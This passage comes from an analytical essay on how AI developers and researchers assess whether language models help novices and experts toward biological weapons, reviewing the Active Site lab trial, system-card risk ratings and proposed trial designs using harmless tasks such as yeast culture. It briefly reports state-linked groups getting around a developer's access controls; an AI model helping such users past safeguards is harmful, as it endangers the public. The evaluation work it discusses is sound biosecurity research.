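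The effect on the trial's main outcome, finishing all three core tasks, would have been smaller in absolute terms. Only 14 people with models produced the virus, so better help with cloning could not have raised the number of finishers above 14. If success at cloning were unrelated to success at virus production, a 41% success rate at cloning would give about 6 finishers. If the additional people who succeeded at cloning had been as good at the other tasks as the 12 who actually did, of whom 4 finished, about 11 would have finished. In the group without models, 5 finished. So without the advice errors, models might have doubled the completion rate or barely raised it.

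### Execution is more than manual skill

Of the 29 people who had a correct plan, 17 still failed at "execution", which here means everything after the choice of pieces and method. That includes interpreting results, deciding what to change and checking the DNA sequence of what they had made, so a lack of manual skill may not explain all of the failures. Models could have given bad advice on any of this, and the recount would not have shown it.

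The trial's intermediate results suggest that manual skill was not the whole problem. To succeed at cloning, people had to make two products that each exactly matched its target. With models, 22 people made at least one product that was correct or nearly so, but only 12 completed the task. The other 10 could clearly do the physical work, since each got a usable or nearly usable result at least once. They may have failed because they were unreliable, ran out of time, or had the wrong plan for the second product.

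Without models, 18 people got this far and 14 completed the task. The larger drop among people with models could easily be chance. It is still worth investigating, because the transcripts might show whether the models misled people at this point or whether they had too little time left.

This method also works much less well for the other tasks. In cloning, the researchers knew which choices were correct, and participants wrote down what they chose. In cell culture, a participant might receive good advice about when to act but misjudge the state of the cells. The notebook might record only that the cells died, which could result from bad advice, poor technique or a poor description of the problem to the model. We therefore shouldn't assume that planning errors were as common in the other tasks as in cloning.

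### Whose mistake was a wrong choice?

The notebooks show what people used but not why they chose it. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without them, but Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. This was because models often got the details of cloning wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

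This is good evidence that bad advice was common. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do, so bad advice is hard to separate from poor use. When a beginner leaves out an important detail, a better model's reply might be a question about it instead of a guess. An expert who supplied all the relevant information might have got a correct answer from the same 2025 model that gave a beginner bad advice.

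Beginners are also less able to spot a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason their result differed from studies in which trained researchers worked productively with AI.

Righetti lists among the challenges for future trials the need to go through hundreds of pages to find where models gave wrong advice. Researchers could make this easier by asking participants to record, at each important decision, what they chose, where the idea came from and how confident they were. Researchers could then distinguish participants who followed a wrong answer from those who rejected a right one, which they can't do from a notebook alone.

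### What better models would change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the 2025 transcripts. They expect that trials with newer models could show greater uplift. Greater uplift seems likely for cloning, where participants with model access often failed before reaching any step that required manual skill.

The size of the gain is much less certain. Flawless advice on cloning could raise the share of people with a correct plan from 38% to 100%. If execution stayed the same, that would multiply success at cloning by at most 2.7. For a larger gain, models would also have to improve execution, for example by helping people work out why an attempt failed. The finding about newer models concerns the quality of their advice and doesn't show whether novices would succeed more often in a laboratory.

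A better answer also helps only if the person acts on it. Putting a question from an old conversation to a newer model can show that the model answers it correctly, but not whether the participant would have believed the answer, understood it or asked a useful follow-up. Zhang and colleagues found that novices working with models often scored lower than the models did alone, so novices would probably miss some of the benefit of better advice too.

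Old transcripts are also less useful for finding new mistakes than for studying known ones. Most participants never got through cloning, so there is less evidence about how models advise beginners on later problems. If newer models get more people past cloning, more of them will reach problems that few novices in the trial had to ask about.

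## How developers have turned test results into risk judgements

Developers can't run a large laboratory trial on every new model, so they judge from other evidence whether it could help a novice make a weapon, and explain their reasoning in system cards. In 2024, OpenAI said its models could not enable novices because the work requires hands-on skill. By 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic were adding safeguards because they could not show that their models were safe. In both periods, the evidence came mostly from written tests.

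### OpenAI's judgement of o1

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model needs extra safeguards. In the 2024 version, a model was "medium" risk if it meaningfully helped existing experts create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. It was "high" risk if it enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create one. OpenAI could release a medium-risk model as it was, but it could release a high-risk model only after safeguards had lowered the risk to medium.

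In September 2024, OpenAI (2024) rated o1-preview, an early version of its o1 reasoning model, as medium risk for biology. It said the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not enable non-experts to create one, because doing so "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

OpenAI had not yet tested this in a laboratory. It was developing a laboratory evaluation with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and in the meantime used written questions as an early indicator. Some of its other results were not reassuring. Biologists read o1-preview's procedures, without trying them, and compared them with the best answers that experts had written using the internet. In 74% of comparisons, they thought the model's procedure would be easier to carry out in a laboratory.

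Luca Righetti, later a senior author of the Active Site trial, objected soon after the release. He argued that a written test can support OpenAI's conclusion only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly fails it. Similarly, someone who can't lift 20 kilograms can't lift 50, but someone who can lift 20 or can't lift 80 might still be able to lift 50. The table applies Righetti's conditions to the three multiple-choice tests that OpenAI used as proxies for laboratory help.

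| Test | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | o1-preview | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Plausibly | 81% | About 79%, with the internet |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Unclear | 69% | Not reported at the time |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning how to combine pieces of DNA) | No | 39% | 60%, with specialised software |

o1-preview did about as well as experts on the easiest test. It did clearly worse than experts only on Cloning Scenarios. That test consists of tricky problems from professional research, so a model could fail it and still be useful to a beginner. Three months later, OpenAI supplied the missing expert score for the tacit knowledge test, a median of 57%, which meant that o1-preview had done better than most experts on that test too.

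These comparisons slightly favour o1-preview, because OpenAI scored the model's most common answer from 32 attempts, which is usually more accurate than a single attempt. Even if we subtract several points, o1-preview didn't clearly fail the first two tests. Righetti said he couldn't tell whether it met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could either. He did not claim that the model was dangerous.

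Another problem with OpenAI's stated reason is that it doesn't depend on the test results. If novices are safe to ignore because models can't replace hands-on skill, a model with perfect scores on all three tests would get the same rating. The reason also wrongly assumes that a model must replace hands-on skill to be high risk. OpenAI's definition of high risk was about assistance that enables a beginner to succeed, and a model could provide this by helping the beginner learn the skill faster.

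In December 2024, OpenAI reached the same conclusion for the full o1 model, with better evidence. When OpenAI removed the answer options from ProtocolQA, every model scored below the median expert. On BioLP-Bench, a similar published test, o1 scored 33% to 34%, compared with an expert average of 38.4%. These results give OpenAI's conclusion some support, but a model only four or five points behind the experts could still be a useful adviser to someone who knows almost nothing.

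OpenAI also described its evaluations as a lower bound on risk, because better prompting, further training or months of use might reveal abilities that its tests had missed. This caution is sensible, but it undermines the claim about novices, because a lower bound on a model's abilities can't show that the model is incapable of something.

### From "shown to be dangerous" to "not shown to be safe"

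Anthropic took a different approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is a set of stricter protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain or make such weapons. Ho and Berg quote Anthropic's explanation that the step was precautionary and provisional because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

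Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 cites trials of written plans, benchmarks, automated virology tasks and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model. None of these took place in a laboratory. In the trial of written plans, the gain from using Opus 4 was well below the level that Anthropic had associated with significant additional risk. This result would have been a reason not to act if Anthropic had required proof of danger.

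OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. As a precaution, it treated the system as "High" in biology.

OpenAI and Anthropic had changed how they responded to unclear evidence. OpenAI had released o1-preview without special safeguards because it saw insufficient reason to think novices could succeed with it. In 2025, both companies added safeguards because they could not be confident that novices would fail. Anthropic also treated the importance of tacit knowledge as an open question. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, Anthropic says it would worry less if the need for tacit knowledge were enough to stop any novice, and that finding out requires large laboratory experiments.

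A simple calculation shows why a high score can justify precautions without showing that a model is dangerous. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a model could substantially help novices. A model that could would pass a written test 95% of the time. One that couldn't would still pass 70% of the time, because the test leaves out most of what makes laboratory work hard. Then

$$P(\text{help} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.7} \approx 37\%$$

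The pass barely changes our estimate, whereas a failure might have let us rule the risk out. If every leading model now passes the test, we learn nothing from a pass, and our estimate stays at the original 30%.

Whether to act then depends on costs. If safeguards would prevent the harm entirely, they are worth having when

$$P(\text{help}) > \frac{\text{cost of safeguards}}{\text{expected harm without them, if the model can help}}$$

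If the expected harm is 20 times the cost of the safeguards, the threshold for adopting them is 5%, and both 30% and 37% are far above it. But somebody confident that tacit knowledge stops novices might start at 2%. The same pass would raise their estimate only to 2.7%, so they would reject the safeguards. These two people disagree about tacit knowledge, but they can both be reading the test correctly.

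This is why Ho and Berg could conclude both that existing evaluations give no strong evidence that models enable amateurs and that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. The safeguards also restricted ordinary users much less than withholding the model would have, since Anthropic says it used automated classifiers to block a limited class of harmful information.

If applied consistently, the precautionary rule would be hardest on developers that test nothing, because they can't rule anything out. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. But each company writes its own framework, so the rule doesn't bind a company that hasn't adopted it. Anthropic's testing led it to restrict its own model, while a competitor could avoid having to decide on restrictions by not testing.

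### What the 2026 system cards say about novices

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) sets out the current version of this reasoning. A model now counts as "High" if it can give novices meaningful assistance in creating known severe threats. OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main bottlenecks is learning laboratory skills, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". In 2024, it used this barrier as a reason to dismiss the risk from novices. It now tries to measure how much a model helps people overcome the barrier, but still uses written questions.

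OpenAI ran four such tests. Each has an "indicative threshold" based on how well experts did. Astra refused many questions, so OpenAI also reports a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
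| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes the tacit knowledge test only because of how OpenAI counts refusals. The test has 60 questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and about 16 refusals. Astra needed 10 more correct answers to reach the threshold. It got about 86% of the questions it answered right, so it probably would have reached the threshold without refusals, unless the refused questions were much harder. OpenAI's assumption is therefore reasonable, but it treats the model as dangerous when the result is uncertain.

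Astra's success on TroubleshootingBench is more significant, because every model OpenAI tested in August 2025 scored below the experts' threshold. Astra still falls short on open-ended ProtocolQA, but mainly because the experts' threshold is higher on that test, since its scores on the two tests are only seven points apart.

OpenAI concludes that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High". Its evidence includes previous laboratory uplift studies, but it reports no new laboratory trial with Astra. It says that such studies "may ultimately change this conclusion".

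Developers can adopt a precautionary classification based on a few written tests, but they would find it very hard to collect the evidence to remove it. They would need a much more informative study than the Active Site trial, which was too small to rule out a doubling of the completion rate. Newer models might also be available before a larger trial finished.

Anthropic's recent documents are less consistent about novices. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's framework. According to *RSP Evaluations*, the new policy focuses less on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report covering its models together every three to six months.

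The policy still distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on the policy, Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" the CB-1 threshold by April 2026, partly because the information it provides saves even experts substantial time.

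Saving experts time is weak evidence that a model has "likely crossed" CB-1, which is a stronger claim than "we can't rule it out". Experts can recognise good advice and already know how to carry it out, while CB-1 is about people who may be able to do neither. In Anthropic's written trial with this model, nobody produced a complete protocol. Two months later, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave only limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons, and said this judgement was uncertain.

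Anthropic ran only automated tests on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. It held no uplift trials or expert red-teaming because it considered the model no more advanced than Mythos 5, an existing model. Opus 5 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, well above the expert average, and met Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for notable capability on both long virology tasks. Anthropic gave it the same level of ASL-3 protection as its predecessor.

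Skipping human trials makes sense if their results wouldn't change the safeguards. But without the trials, Anthropic has no direct measurement of how much more Opus 5 would help a novice than earlier models did. The same ASL-3 protection could apply to a model that only just justifies precautions and to one that makes novices ten times as likely to succeed.

### Judgements about skilled actors

Developers increasingly focus on whether models could help people who are already experts, whose manual skill is not in doubt.

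OpenAI's next threshold, "Critical", covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI tested Astra on four computer-based prediction tasks in protein and virus biology, and Astra did not reach the threshold on any of them. Three of the tasks are scored against unpublished laboratory data, but nobody tested whether Astra could help an expert in a laboratory.

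OpenAI's argument here is better than its argument about o1-preview. It explains that predicting how small changes affect a well-studied protein is a more constrained task than designing something new, so a poor result may indicate limited capability. This is close to Righetti's condition that the test should be easier than the dangerous activity. Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60, but it is hard to say whether it clearly failed, because OpenAI admits that the threshold was difficult to set and relied partly on a survey of 14 experts. A model could also be bad at this kind of prediction and still help an expert plan experiments or work out why they failed.

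Anthropic is less reassuring about experts, saying in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. It still placed the model below the CB-2 threshold, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5 shows that developers can now conclude little from automated tests at this level. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on them, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic judged it less capable overall. Part of the evidence was an exercise in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project on its own. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in another, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

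The exercise resembles real research more than a set of questions does, and a model that can't finish a project is less useful to an expert who wants to delegate one. But Anthropic ran the exercise only three times, with an early version of Opus 5. An expert working with the model might also notice that it was stuck and tell it to move on, so the exercise may understate what they could do together.

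Anthropic acknowledges that automated tests may miss improvements in general research ability and the complications of real research. It returned to testing with people for its next leading model, Mythos 5.1, and again concluded that the model did not reach CB-2. MCNAIR's review of that decision notes the dependence on human-intensive evaluations and found no new automated test for this threshold since May. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's release in two forms. Fable 5.1 is available for general use, with safeguards that block certain high-risk work in fields such as biology, while Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards.

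Some evidence about skilled users comes from outside the tests. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December and August in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments to enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that research groups associated with "state actors of concern" routinely get around its access controls, but said they did not show that an attack was imminent.

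By contrast, in a survey that Bettelheim and Owens also cite, more than 100 national security experts said the main threat from AI was that it lowers the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Five cases can't show that the experts are wrong. Anthropic sees only the misuse it detects, and a novice's basic questions may look like a student's. But the cases show that concern about skilled users isn't hypothetical, and the argument that beginners lack hands-on skill doesn't apply to those users.

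### Overstating and understating the danger

Critics of written tests worry that companies overstate the danger when they infer real-world risk from answers to questions. This criticism has little force against the original ASL-3 decision, because Anthropic claimed only that it couldn't rule the risk out. It applies much better to the claim that a model has likely crossed a threshold for helping novices. The Active Site results, published two months before that assessment, gave no clear sign that models help novices complete a long sequence of laboratory tasks. Newer models may well do better, but nobody had shown this in a laboratory.

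The opposite worry is that companies can use tacit knowledge as a convenient excuse. Ho and Berg point out that developers have an incentive to under-report biological capabilities, because a worrying result leads to more safety requirements. A high rating for o1-preview would have delayed its release. This incentive is a good reason to distrust a reassuring argument that no test result could have overturned, though it doesn't show that OpenAI acted in bad faith.

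OpenAI was probably right that o1-preview would not enable novices, since hardly any participants in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks, even with considerably better models. But the trial gives little support to OpenAI's reason, which was that models can't replace hands-on skill. Many participants learned manual techniques without a model, and many of those with one failed at cloning because their plan was wrong, which better advice could fix. If OpenAI had kept relying on that reason, it could have given every later model the same reassuring rating, however good the model's advice became.

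For decisions about safeguards, understating the danger is a worse mistake than overstating it when the safeguards are narrow and the possible harm is very large. Overstating it does more damage when governments or the public treat a precautionary label as a measurement. Developers could reduce this confusion by publishing two separate figures, their estimate of the probability that a model would enable a novice and the probability at which they add safeguards. Anthropic has already done some of this work. Ho and Berg quote its statement in the Claude 4 card that its best estimates of real-world uplift rely on a probabilistic model. If developers published the inputs to such a model, readers could see how much of a risk judgement comes from test results and how much from an assumption about tacit knowledge.

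## How hands-on know-how could be measured

Developers' judgements about novices depend on how much a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back, which no trial has measured directly. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists tacit knowledge, laboratory skill and troubleshooting among the things its written trial does not capture. The Active Site trial took place in a laboratory, but it had only two groups, so it could only estimate how much models help beyond what the internet provides. With two more groups, researchers could also measure how much novices would gain from perfect instructions and how much they need a teacher.

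### Four groups and a harmless task

Researchers can study hands-on skill without going near a dangerous organism. Suppose the task is to grow baker's yeast to a set number of living cells without contamination. The researchers randomly assign novices to four groups, which have:

- the internet only
- the internet and a language model
- the internet and a correct protocol, which an expert has written for this laboratory and its equipment
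- the internet, the same protocol and a human mentor, who can watch, explain and demonstrate but not touch the participant's samples

A technician should first check that the task works with the materials provided, as Romero-Severson and colleagues arranged before their Los Alamos pilot. The last two groups differ only in the mentor, so the gap between their success rates estimates the effect of know-how that the written protocol cannot convey. The table gives invented success rates for three parts of the work.

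| Part of the work | Internet | Model | Protocol | Mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what to feed the yeast | 30% | 50% | 80% | 85% |
| Keeping the culture uncontaminated | 30% | 35% | 40% | 80% |
| Finding out why a culture has stopped growing | 30% | 60% | 40% | 80% |

In the first row, the mentor adds only 5 points, so correct text is nearly enough. The model adds 20 of the 50 points that a correct protocol would add, so a model with better advice could help much more. In the second row, the mentor adds 40 points. The model already helps almost as much as the protocol, so more accurate instructions would help its users little.

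The mentor also adds 40 points in the third row, but here the model beats the protocol and covers half of the gap. Since this model communicates only in text, that half can't depend on demonstration. It probably consists of weak tacit knowledge, which people can put into words when asked the right question, or of advice that makes practice more efficient. A trial with only the first two groups would show gains of 20, 5 and 30 points, but not which of them could have been larger.

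The gap between the protocol and mentor groups somewhat overstates what text can't convey, because a mentor also answers questions, many of which an expert could answer in writing. A fifth group could have an expert who communicates only by text message. If 50% of that group kept their cultures uncontaminated, 10 of the gap's 40 percentage points would come from written conversation and the other 30 from having someone in the room. The texting expert is also a fairer standard for a chatbot than a fixed protocol.

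Researchers could separate planning from execution more directly by having different people write the protocol and carry it out. A reader's comment on SecureBio's essay about evidence suggests that people write a protocol with a model's help and a trusted practitioner then tests it in a laboratory. The practitioner's success rate would measure the quality of the plans. Novices could also carry out an expert's protocol, and their success rate would measure their execution. These are the two factors in the simple model of success. Rodriguez and colleagues had to reconstruct them from notebooks. The practitioner would need to follow each plan literally and record every gap, since a skilled person tends to correct a bad plan without noticing.

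### Outcomes other than success or failure

A pass-or-fail result at the end of a trial hides most of what people learned. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the task into segments and letting everyone attempt each one, even if they failed the one before. In the harder Active Site tasks, few novices reached the later steps, so the trial provides little evidence about those steps. If researchers give everyone a working sample at the start of each segment, they can see whether the groups differ at steps that need information or at steps that need hands-on skill.

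When most people eventually succeed, it is useful to measure how many attempts they need. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success without a mentor and a 30% chance with one. After ten attempts, 89% and 97% will have succeeded, which looks like a small difference. But the average number of attempts needed is 5 without a mentor and 3.3 with one. Counting attempts could test the estimate by Jia and colleagues that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. The analysis must include people who never succeed. Otherwise, a mentor who helps the slowest learners succeed will seem to make learning slower, because those learners' many attempts raise the average.

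Researchers can test whether people have acquired a skill or are only following instructions by taking away the model, protocol or mentor and asking everyone to repeat the task a few weeks later. A large drop in performance among people who had the model would mean that they relied on it for decisions they never learned to make. This test is better evidence of what people learned than of danger, because an attacker could usually keep using the model.

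The pipetting test in the Active Site trial shows how to measure technique itself. Participants diluted a yellow food dye, and an instrument measured how much light each sample absorbed. To pass, they had to get every dilution within 5% of the correct value, and repeated samples could vary by at most 5%. Hong and colleagues used this mainly as a pass-or-fail test, but the two percentages are more informative. Samples that are all 8% too strong suggest a wrong calculation or setting, which a sentence of advice might fix, while samples that scatter widely around the correct value suggest inconsistent handling.

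Romero-Severson and colleagues also propose using mislabelled samples or incomplete materials to create a problem that is hard to diagnose without a model. This would be a physical version of a troubleshooting question, except that participants would have to notice the fault themselves. Researchers would need to warn them beforehand that some materials might be faulty.

| Outcome | Tacit knowledge it mainly measures | Main weakness |
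|---|---|---|
| Progress by step | Weak or somatic, depending on the step | Early progress may not lead to a finished product |
| Attempts and time to competence | Somatic, because it comes with practice | A better plan also reduces attempts |
| Repeating the task without help | Somatic, and any weak tacit knowledge the person has learned | A real user may still have the model |
| Technique scored by an instrument | Somatic | Leaves out most planning |
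| Finding a planted fault | Weak, plus the eye to notice a problem | Covers only faults that researchers thought of |

None of these outcomes measures communal tacit knowledge when participants work alone, because they have no group routines to draw on. Researchers would have to study teams. For example, they could have 40 teams each practise brewing for a month and then reshuffle the members of half of them. Everyone would have had the same amount of practice, so if the reshuffled teams did worse, the difference would estimate what the teams that stayed together knew collectively.

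A second experiment could copy what happened at Stepnogorsk with a harmless process. In each trial, one team would hand over its brewing method to another, either with documents alone or with documents and a visit. Some of the receiving teams without a visit would also get a language model, to test whether a model can replace the visitors. Such studies are expensive because each team counts as one result, however many members it has.

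### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a doubling of the Active Site completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. This gives

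$$n = \frac{6.18 \times (0.0616 + 0.1146)}{0.066^2} \approx 250$$

Fisher's exact test, which Hong and colleagues used because so few people finished, would need about 280 people per group. According to Righetti's post for METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 people, in four groups of 250, would cost roughly $12 million, though the real figure should be lower because Righetti says most of the costs are fixed.

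Studies with graded outcomes need far fewer people. Raising the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% multiplies the odds of success by 2.15. The next table assumes that help multiplies the odds of getting past any stage by the same factor.

| Outcome | People per group | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing everything (6.6% → 13.2%) | 250 | 1,000 |
| Passing a stage that half of people reach without help (50% → 68%) | 86 | 344 |
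| Progress on a six-level scale, with people spread evenly across the levels | 65 | 260 |

Most of the saving comes from measuring an outcome that varies more between people. If 93% of a group fail, a pass/fail measure gives the same result for those who nearly finished and those who never started.

The assumption behind the table is strong. If a model helps people start but not finish, graded scores will rise even though no more people finish. Researchers should therefore also report how many people finish, even when a trial is too small to test for a difference in that number.

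Testing technique on the first day can further reduce the number of participants needed. If first-day scores correlate at 0.6 with final scores on the same numerical scale, adjusting for them reduces that number by 36%. The mentor group needs extra people, however, because novices with the same mentor share that mentor's strengths and weaknesses. If each mentor teaches ten people and differences between mentors account for 5% of the variation in results, the group has to be 1.45 times as large.

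A trial large enough to detect a gap may still give only a rough estimate of its size. With 65 people per group and success rates of 40% with the protocol and 80% with the mentor, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 25 to 55 percentage points. An estimate of how much of the gap a model closes would be even less precise.

### Whether written tests can predict laboratory uplift

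Developers can't run even the smaller trial for every new model, so SecureBio wants to find "correlates of uplift", written tests that predict laboratory results. The name comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured immune responses to estimate how well a vaccine will protect people.

To find a written test that predicts laboratory uplift, researchers would measure the uplift from several models on several tasks, and test each model on written questions about the same tasks. They would use some of the results to estimate how scores relate to uplift, then check whether that relationship predicts the rest. A test that passes could give an early estimate of a new model's uplift before its release.

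If the true correlation between test scores and uplift is 0.6, researchers need about 16 combinations of task and model for an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming they measure uplift perfectly. If half the variation in their uplift measurements is noise, they need about 33 combinations. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of uplift studies includes just three laboratory trials, two of them small pilots.

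The Active Site result can't be tied to a single model, because participants could use models from three companies, sometimes several at once. A better trial would assign each person to one model and include both an older model and a new one. It would test both at the same time, because people also get better at using chatbots from year to year.

A troubleshooting test might predict laboratory uplift only because newer models are better at nearly everything, in which case a general test would work just as well. Righetti notes that benchmark scores in different domains often appear highly correlated. Researchers should check whether the laboratory questions predict uplift better than a general test does, and whether they predict which tasks a model helps with most.

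BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks from everyday laboratory work that OpenAI published in November 2026, is one new candidate. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, existing benchmarks rely on charts and images that scientists selected for papers, while everyday work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. BioBasicsBench is more realistic because raw data is closer to what a struggling novice would show a model. Researchers would still have to compare its scores with laboratory results to learn whether it predicts uplift.

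### Mechanisms or statistical significance

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that uplift studies should aim for statistical significance. They argue that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense here because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and outcomes are too hard to measure. They would prefer a detailed description of what happens at each segment, including the number and type of mistakes and how people interact with the model. They consider these observations as important as the success rates.

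The best argument for this view is that knowing how a model helps or hinders novices can stay useful after that model is obsolete. If observers learn that novices get confused when a model describes the wrong equipment, they can check the next model for the same fault fairly quickly. An average effect measured on last year's model is much harder to update.

Their case against hypothesis tests is weaker. Differences between people mean that a trial needs more participants, but random assignment is meant to stop those differences from favouring one group. Without a comparison group, an observer who sees a model solve somebody's problem may not know whether the person would have solved it with a search engine ten minutes later. Preregistration also matters more when the data are rich, because researchers who can choose among hundreds of observations will usually find some that fit their expectations.

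They offer a rule of thumb for sample size: the group with a model should be about as large as 1 divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, this means at least 100 people, which they say suits a study meant to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But if uplift occurs in 1% of people, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one case, and a 95% chance requires about 300 people. It's also unclear why an attacker's persistence should determine how often a model helps.

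In practice the two sides want much the same thing. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend at least one large experiment, perhaps run by a consortium, to identify exactly where uplift occurs, followed by benchmarks based on the results. If researchers preregister a large trial and keep transcripts and notebooks, they can estimate the average effect and see how it came about. Small pilots are still useful for choosing tasks and finding faults in the design, as long as nobody treats them as evidence that uplift is absent.

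### Results that go out of date

Righetti says the Active Site trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so they can't use a trial of this kind to decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

Righetti proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to validate the cheaper tests that developers run on each model. If constant evidence became necessary, researchers could keep recruiting new participants as models came out. He adds the condition that developers must be able to tighten safeguards after a worrying result. They can't do this with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

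He thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so a trial would fall within the cost range of a major benchmark, and models tend to beat new benchmarks within months. Funding may also be getting easier to find. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. A series of laboratory trials would cost a small fraction of that, but with so much company funding, an independent body would need to control their design and publication.

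Some results stay valid longer than others. The reader who commented on SecureBio's essay points out that if one model shows uplift, its successor presumably does too. A null result may not hold for the next model, which may be the first to help. Results from the protocol and mentor groups should stay valid fairly long, since they don't depend on a model. The internet group is harder to keep constant as AI features spread through ordinary websites. Even with these features blocked, 4 of the 76 people in Active Site's internet group reported occasionally using AI tools.

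### The missing studies of experts

Trained biologists can probably use a model's advice better than novices can, so they may gain more from it. But they have less to learn and usually have colleagues to ask, so their gain could be small. No published laboratory trial has settled this.

Righetti says the gap exists because expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define in novel research than in an established procedure, and dual-use work by experts needs closer oversight. He wants researchers to start piloting such studies now. Active Site also thinks it could extend its method to people at other skill levels, such as doctoral students.

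When experts are scarce, each one can do several tasks, some with a model and some without. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a computer science study that did this, in which five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers. Two or three researchers worked on each paper, at least one with an AI agent and at least one without. They did their tasks in a random order so that practice would not favour either condition.

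Detecting a gain of half a standard deviation takes about 100 experts if each works either with a model or without one. If each expert does one task with a model and one without, and a person's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.6, it takes about 20. The tasks have to be different enough that people can't carry over what they learned from the model. Even if the comparison is precise, 20 volunteers may not be representative of other experts.

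### Video guidance and automated laboratories

Most of these designs assume that a person types questions and does the physical work. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, in which smart glasses stream video to an AI. The AI compares what the wearer does with a written protocol, talks them through each step and points out lapses in technique. A novice would get advice on a problem without having to notice it first, which removes one of the main limits of text.

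Researchers could test such a system by adding a study group between the one that uses the text model and the one that has a mentor. The result is hard to predict because volunteers in early sessions at Los Alamos found a video and voice version of ChatGPT distracting and generally went back to text. Some also had trouble pointing the camera at their work. Purpose-built glasses may solve that problem, but they won't improve the wearer's manual skill.

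Automation may remove the need for a person with hands-on skill. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. After more than 36,000 experiments, the cost of making a harmless fluorescent protein was $422 per gram, compared with the previous record of $698. People chose the goal and set the limits. They also improved some of the materials at the same stage as they gave GPT-5 internet access and analysis tools, so without separate groups, nobody can tell how much of that stage's improvement came from the model.

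Working in an automated laboratory takes its own tacit knowledge. Users interviewed for *Creativity in the BioFoundry* (2026) missed having cues such as the colour of a culture when working out what had gone wrong. They had detailed machine logs instead, but one participant said users often don't use them. A person in this setting needs less skill at pipetting and more at interpreting data from equipment they never touched. Researchers should therefore test the setting they are worried about, since results from people working by hand may not apply to people who can send instructions to a robot.

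### Limits on realistic tests

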